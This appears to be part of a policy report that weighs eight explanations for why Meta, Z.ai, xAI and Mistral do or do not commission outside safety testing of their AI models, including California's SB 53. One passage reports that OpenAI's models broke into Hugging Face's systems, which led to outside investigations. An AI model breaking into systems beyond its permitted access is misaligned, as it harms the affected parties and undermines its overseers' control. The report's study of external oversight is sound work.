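Meta's framework comes closest to specifying who decides about testing. It gives that power to Wang and the Director of Alignment and Risk, who supports him. This makes it more reasonable to use Wang's views for Meta, though Zuckerberg chose him and could presumably overrule him. The framework doesn't state whether the board can stop a release.

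The xAI entry comes from its August 2025 framework, which the company has since replaced. If nobody at xAI had clear responsibility for outside testing, Musk's fears could have been real and still had little effect. An unproven claim by former employee Devin Kim gives this some support. Kim says a co-founder tried to avoid EU tests until Musk stepped in, which would mean that other people were making such decisions and that Musk was more careful than the co-founder. If the claim is true, Musk's beliefs would explain less of what xAI does, because the company's testing would depend on whether he heard about a problem in time.

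## Which explanations of why companies commission outside testing fit these cases?

A company might have outsiders test its models for at least eight reasons, including a leader's fear of AI. None of the eight explains all four cases considered here: Meta's increase in reported testing, Z.ai's decrease, xAI's unnamed testers and Mistral's silence. The idea that more capable models call for more testing fits slightly better than the others, but it doesn't explain Z.ai's decrease, which is the case with the clearest evidence of a real change.

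### Eight explanations and what they predict

- Customers may reward outside testing, because it helps a developer stand out when governments and regulated industries choose suppliers, as *Frontier AI Auditing* argues. Companies that sell to such buyers should then test the most, and they should name their testers.
- Testing may build ties with government, since Charnock and colleagues, in their paper on access, expect officials to trust a developer more when evaluators can examine its models closely. Companies that want public contracts or political goodwill should then test the most, preferably with government institutes.
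- Governments may hold expertise that companies lack, and *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that UK AISI and CAISI found safety problems that developers fixed before release. Companies should then use government institutes for the subjects they understand least, and small companies should rely on them most.
- Testing may reduce legal exposure, because it helps a company show that it followed best practice, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Companies should then test more when a new law takes effect or when lawsuits against them mount.
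- Testing may ward off regulation, since *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that early voluntary norms influence what later rules can realistically demand. Companies that oppose strict rules should then publicise their outside tests while lawmakers are debating them.
- Safety staff may demand it, because managers find an outsider's warning harder to ignore. Companies with large safety teams should then test the most, and testing should fall when those people leave.
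- Leaders may fear the risks, and *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that people who expect faster progress, and so greater danger, should want outside assessment to improve faster. Companies with worried leaders should then test more than others.
- More capable models may call for it, since *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that scrutiny should increase with a model's abilities. Each company should then test its newer models more than its older ones, and the leading companies should test more than those behind them.

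These sources mostly argue that outside testing would be useful, not that its usefulness has persuaded any company to commission it. Five of the arguments come from a single paper that openly promotes auditing.

The argument about staff has the least published support. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes pressure on safety teams to narrow their work or approve a model early so it can launch on time. Such pressure would give those teams good reason to want outside backing, but the paper doesn't claim that any of them asked for it.

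The same paper also weakens its argument about government expertise. It says most governments struggle to hire and retain enough specialists and to keep up with new models, and it argues that private firms should do most of the auditing.

### Why changes within one company count for more

Nine companies are too few to separate the effects of eight causes. If each cause is either present or absent at a company, there are 2⁸ = 256 combinations, and nine companies can cover at most nine of them. Even a simple statistical model would have to estimate nine numbers (one for each cause, plus a baseline), so it could usually fit the data from nine companies perfectly even if none of the causes had any effect.

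The causes also tend to occur together. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have business customers, dealings with governments, several safety teams, leaders who have warned of catastrophe, and very capable models. Comparing them with Mistral can't show which of these differences matters.

Comparing two models from the same company removes many of the differences between companies. Z.ai, a Chinese company, reported outside testing of GLM-4.6 but none of GLM-5, and it released both models with open weights. Its nationality and its open weights therefore can't explain the change by themselves. But a change within one company is only one observation, and several causes can change at once, as they did at Meta.

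Unreported tests can distort both kinds of comparison. If two companies each had outsiders test all ten of their models, but one reported every test and the other reported only four, a researcher would see testing rates of 100% and 40%. The researcher would then look for the cause of a difference that doesn't exist.

The same mistake is possible within one company. If a developer has always used outside testers but starts reporting them in 2026, its testing seems to increase that year, and anything else that happened in 2026 looks like a possible cause. Some of the eight causes may also affect reporting directly. A disclosure law or customers' requests for documents can lead a company to publish more without testing more, which makes both explanations look better supported than they are.

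This problem affects some of the four cases more than others. Z.ai answered both surveys, so its fall is the best evidence of a real change. Meta and xAI each answered only one, though Meta's safety report also documents much of its later testing. Mistral has never answered, so its silence is the weakest evidence of the four.

### California's disclosure law as a test case

The legal explanation is the easiest to test, because California's disclosure law covers both Meta and xAI. According to AGORA's online copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer needs only a paragraph in a model card to report the role of outside evaluators, and doesn't have to name them.

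The rule applies to developers that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Meta and xAI presumably meet both conditions, although Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* found that xAI had not disclosed how much computing power it used for Grok 3.

To address opponents' concerns, lawmakers removed from the bill a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, according to a California Assembly committee's analysis. The final law requires only reporting.

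If the law led companies to commission outside tests, Meta and xAI should both have commissioned more after it took effect in January 2026. If it only led companies to report outside testing, both should have written something about it, but the amount of testing could still differ widely between them.

xAI's record barely changed when the law took effect. Before January 2026 it reported outside testing of Grok 4 and none of Grok 4.1. Afterwards it reported some for Grok 4.20, none for Grok 4.5 and some for Grok 4.6. Over the same period Meta went from reporting nothing about Llama 4 to naming ten outside organisations that had worked on Muse Spark. The law may have contributed to Meta's increase, but something else must explain why xAI had no similar increase.

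The law also can't explain why Meta named its evaluators and described their findings in detail, when a short summary without names would have been enough. Companies didn't need the law to start using outside testers, either. OpenAI had nine for GPT-5 months before the law took effect.

xAI might have used more evaluators than it reported. The law lets a company redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. But the company must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can. A company with a large testing programme would therefore have trouble reducing it to one sentence without any explanation.

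The law does not fully explain even what companies report, because the model card for Grok 4.5 contains no statement about outside evaluators. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation warned in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that without outside verification, the state might enforce the law only in egregious cases. A company that expects such weak enforcement has little reason to worry about leaving out the statement.

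Fear of lawsuits could also lead companies to commission testing, but xAI's reported testing didn't rise steadily after the legal actions over Grok's images. Testing can create legal risk too. Charnock and colleagues' paper on embedded assessments lists the discovery of improprieties among the things developers may fear from letting evaluators inside. Because fear of the courts could lead a company either to test or to avoid testing, the explanation is hard to disprove, and a case that fits it is weaker evidence for it.

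California's law can therefore explain why a company reports something about outside testing, but not how much testing it commissions.

### The eight explanations and the four cases

The table is based on each company's public statements, which are assumed to be true. An explanation "fits" if the cause it proposes was present, or changed in the expected direction before the testing changed. It "does not fit" if the cause stayed the same or would have had the opposite effect on testing. "Cannot tell" means outsiders don't know enough about the cause.

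| Explanation | Meta's increase | Z.ai's fall | xAI's unnamed testers | Mistral's silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers reward it | Cannot tell: Meta opened an API only after these tests | Cannot tell: what its customers asked for is private | Does not fit: buyers can't check a tester without a name | Does not fit: Mistral seeks defence work but reports no tests |
| It builds ties with government | Does not fit: Meta used private testers and stayed out of the US programme | Does not fit: Z.ai stopped reporting a state-linked tester | Cannot tell: xAI has an agreement with CAISI, but no test of Grok is public | Cannot tell: Mistral may have reported tests to EU officials privately |
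| Governments hold expertise | Does not fit: private firms did the testing | Does not fit: CAICT presumably kept its expertise | Cannot tell: CAISI could be one of the testers | Does not fit: a smaller company should need the help more |
| It reduces legal exposure | Fits: California's law came first, though it explains the reporting better than the testing | Does not fit: no relevant legal duty seems to have ended | Does not fit: reported testing came and went under the same law | Cannot tell: EU rules let Mistral report privately |
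| It wards off regulation | Fits: Meta opposed several rules and publicised its tests | Cannot tell: Beijing's plans for rules on dangerous abilities are unclear | Does not fit: unnamed testers are unlikely to impress lawmakers | Does not fit: Mistral's leader distrusts strict rules but has no tests to point to |
| Staff demand it | Cannot tell: Meta has a new safety team, but its influence is unknown | Cannot tell: no relevant staff change is public | Fits: xAI seems to have few safety staff | Cannot tell: little is public about its safety staff |
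| Leaders fear the risks | Cannot tell: Wang had warned of catastrophe, but Zuckerberg had not | Does not fit: its leader signed a warning months before GLM-5 | Does not fit: Musk has warned for years | Fits: Mensch dismisses extreme risks |
| More capable models call for it | Fits: Meta rated Muse Spark "high risk" without safeguards | Does not fit: testing fell as Z.ai's models improved | Does not fit: none reported for Grok 4.5, the first of a new family | Fits: its models are weaker than the leaders' |

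None of the explanations fits Z.ai's fall, which counts most against the idea that more capable models need more testing. CAISI found GLM-5.2, the successor to GLM-5, about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. OpenAI had already sent the original GPT-5 to nine outside testers, so Z.ai's models were approaching a level at which OpenAI used a lot of outside testing.

Z.ai's drop from one named outside tester to none may have a minor cause. The tester, CAICT, may have been busy, or its work on GLM-4.6 may have been a single project that nobody renewed. Neither explanation requires a change in the company's beliefs or strategy.

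In Meta's case, by contrast, too many explanations fit. The capability explanation has the best direct evidence, which is Meta's own "high risk" rating. But that rating was about biology and chemistry, which outsiders apparently didn't test, so even this explanation is incomplete.

The explanation that companies commission testing to ward off regulation also fits Meta, which has opposed several rules. But companies can use testing to invite regulation as well. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that leaders of the American aviation industry championed federal certification in the 1920s because they thought aeroplanes would not succeed commercially without it. Anthropic, which supported California's disclosure law, could have a similar motive. If both opponents and supporters of regulation have reasons to test, Meta's opposition is weak evidence that warding off regulation is the motive.

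#### Why xAI's testers have no names

xAI signed its agreement with CAISI in May 2026, after it had reported outside tests of Grok 4 and Grok 4.20. The agreement therefore can't explain those tests, although it could have played a part in the testing of Grok 4.6.

xAI's 2025 survey answers include two details that its model cards leave out. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), xAI said that the outside tests of Grok 4 finished before most of its staff could use the model, which would also put them before the public release. It also said that evaluators could publish their findings after the company had reviewed them. No such report seems to have appeared.

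Leaving out the testers' names also fits xAI's wider habit of withholding information. Stanford CRFM gave the company zero on each of the first 24 indicators in its report, which cover training data and computing power. But by August 2026 xAI had become more selective about what it withheld, and it named its benchmark partners for Grok 4.6.

xAI's testing may be irregular because its safety framework set no schedule for evaluations. METR found in December 2025 that nine of the twelve published frameworks it compared, including Meta's but not xAI's, set out when or how often the company would evaluate its models. A company without a schedule has to decide whether to test each release, and it can easily skip one when it is busy. Most of the eight explanations are about what a company wants, but a company can want outside testing and still have no routine for arranging it.

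#### Why customers explain so little

Customer demand explains these cases less well than one might expect, perhaps because customers can't easily tell good testing from bad. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that careful developers spend more on safety, while less careful ones can make similar claims for little money. xAI, for example, says briefly that outsiders "corroborated" its results, and few buyers could tell whether that work took a day or a month.

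The paper also describes how Underwriters Laboratories certifies consumer products. Companies choose to pay for this certification when people avoid products without it. No large buyer is known to avoid untested frontier models, so this incentive hardly exists yet.

#### Accidents as a ninth explanation

Events in 2026 suggest that security incidents can also lead companies to commission outside testing. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, METR and the research group Redwood Research spent six days inside OpenAI investigating, according to Charnock and colleagues. Amodei and Altman then promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. Musk signalled general support but did not make the same promise.

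The timing gives good reason to think the accidents contributed, although the EU also gained the power to fine developers that summer. The companies have only promised these evaluations, which would cover much more than models awaiting release. Still, a public accident seems to have changed what two companies offered outsiders faster than years of warnings did.

### Reasons for not testing

A company that doesn't commission outside testing may lack a reason to do it, but it may also have reasons against it that have little to do with customers, laws or fear. Four plausible reasons are that its safety staff is small, it is behind the leading developers, it releases its models with open weights, or the state already tests its models.

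#### A small safety staff

Charnock and colleagues warn in their paper on access that supporting outside evaluators could strain a developer's staff. A small company may therefore be less able than a large one to work with outside experts, even though it may need them more.

The companies' own descriptions suggest that their safety staffing differs greatly. OpenAI listed eight safety teams and projects, including one on dangerous abilities, in its 2026 survey answer to the Future of Life Institute. Z.ai listed one centre with at least ten technical staff, who work on immediate product safety such as preventing jailbreaks. The Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

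Staff shortages could explain why Z.ai's and xAI's testing is irregular, since a few busy people might manage it for one model and not the next. But xAI had time to work with a dozen benchmark partners on Grok 4.6, so it is more likely limited by how many people it assigns to safety than by how many it employs. Ready-made contracts and a single contact person for evaluators, which Charnock and colleagues suggest for embedded assessments, could help small developers.

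#### A position behind the leaders

A developer may reasonably think its model adds little danger when a stronger one is already available. The EU code's exemption for models as safe as one already assessed is based on similar reasoning, and Mistral may have relied on that exemption.

The argument has two weaknesses. *Frontier AI Auditing* counts a model as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the best. GLM-5.2 roughly matched GPT-5.2 and came out about six months later, so it would probably qualify. A weaker model can also be easier to misuse than a stronger one if it has fewer safeguards, or if anyone can remove them.

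Meta was also behind when it released Muse Spark, since OpenAI had a more capable model, but Meta still reported extensive outside testing. Being behind may make it easier for a company to skip outside testing, but it doesn't prevent the company from having its models tested.

#### Open-weight release

An open-weight developer can expect outsiders to test its model for free after release. It may also think that safeguards matter less when users can remove them. Both explanations fit DeepSeek, Moonshot and Mistral, as well as Meta's Llama 4.

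OpenAI is a useful counterexample because it has released both open-weight and closed models. *Frontier AI Auditing* mentions that outsiders reviewed the safety work for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight release. Such a review is different from testing the model, but OpenAI evidently didn't think open weights made outside scrutiny pointless. Z.ai's GLM-4.6 is another exception, so other factors can outweigh openness.

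#### A state that already tests

Chinese developers may think outside testing would duplicate the state's checks on chatbots, even though those checks barely cover dangerous abilities. This could help explain why DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot report no other outside testing.

State testing can't explain why xAI and Mistral commission little or no outside testing, because neither faces a comparable check. It also can't explain why Z.ai's outside testing fell, because the state tested chatbots both before and after the drop. At most, Z.ai may have decided that CAICT's work on "general safety issues" overlapped with the regulator's and was not worth repeating.

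These four reasons explain more together than alone. Mistral is smaller than the American developers, behind the leaders and committed to open weights, so it would have three reasons to forgo outside testing even if its leader's views made no difference. Only one of the four, a small safety staff, clearly applies to xAI. If both companies' public statements are complete, xAI's limited testing is therefore harder to excuse than Mistral's.

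### A ranking and its main weakness

Growing model capability ranks first among the explanations, because it fits two cases and Meta's own risk assessment directly supports it. It seems to need a second condition, such as having staff who can arrange the tests. More capable models clearly don't make companies more careful in every respect, since Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development as their models improved (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026).

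The next best explanations are that companies commission outside testing to ward off regulation or to reduce their legal exposure. Both fit Meta, but they explain its publicity better than its testing. The explanation that leaders' fears motivate testing ranks lower because it fits only Mistral, whose testing is the least certain.

The explanation that companies commission outside testing because their staff demand it is hard to rank. It would come first if ranked by the number of cases that fit minus the number that don't, but only because outsiders know too little to contradict it. A few interviews with current or former safety staff could move it to the top or the bottom.

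Explanations based on customers, government ties and government expertise fit none of the four cases, though they might better explain the companies that test the most. Government expertise is a good explanation for why Anthropic and OpenAI keep working with UK AISI, which has found weaknesses in both companies' models, but it poorly explains why Meta began to report outside testing while still refusing to join the US government's programme.

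The most serious objection to this ranking is that it favours explanations that lead companies to publicise their tests. A company that tests to please officials only needs to show officials the results. xAI could have done this through CAISI. Mistral could have done it through the EU's AI Office, because the EU requires disclosure to regulators, whereas California requires public disclosure (the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law*, 2025). In either case, government ties would explain the testing, and the public record would look the same as it does now.

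Setting aside xAI and Mistral leaves Meta and Z.ai, which both answered the 2026 survey. Government ties still explain these two cases poorly. Meta worked with private evaluators and stayed out of the government programme. Z.ai went from naming a state-linked tester to naming none, although a state body could still have tested GLM-5 on its own authority. Government expertise explains the two cases no better.

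However, the capability explanation drops from first place to slightly behind the explanation that companies want to ward off regulation. Both fit Meta, but the capability explanation fails for Z.ai, while it is unclear whether the regulation explanation fits. The objection therefore does little to strengthen the government explanations, but it shows that the ranking at the top depends heavily on two companies that may have done more testing than they reported.
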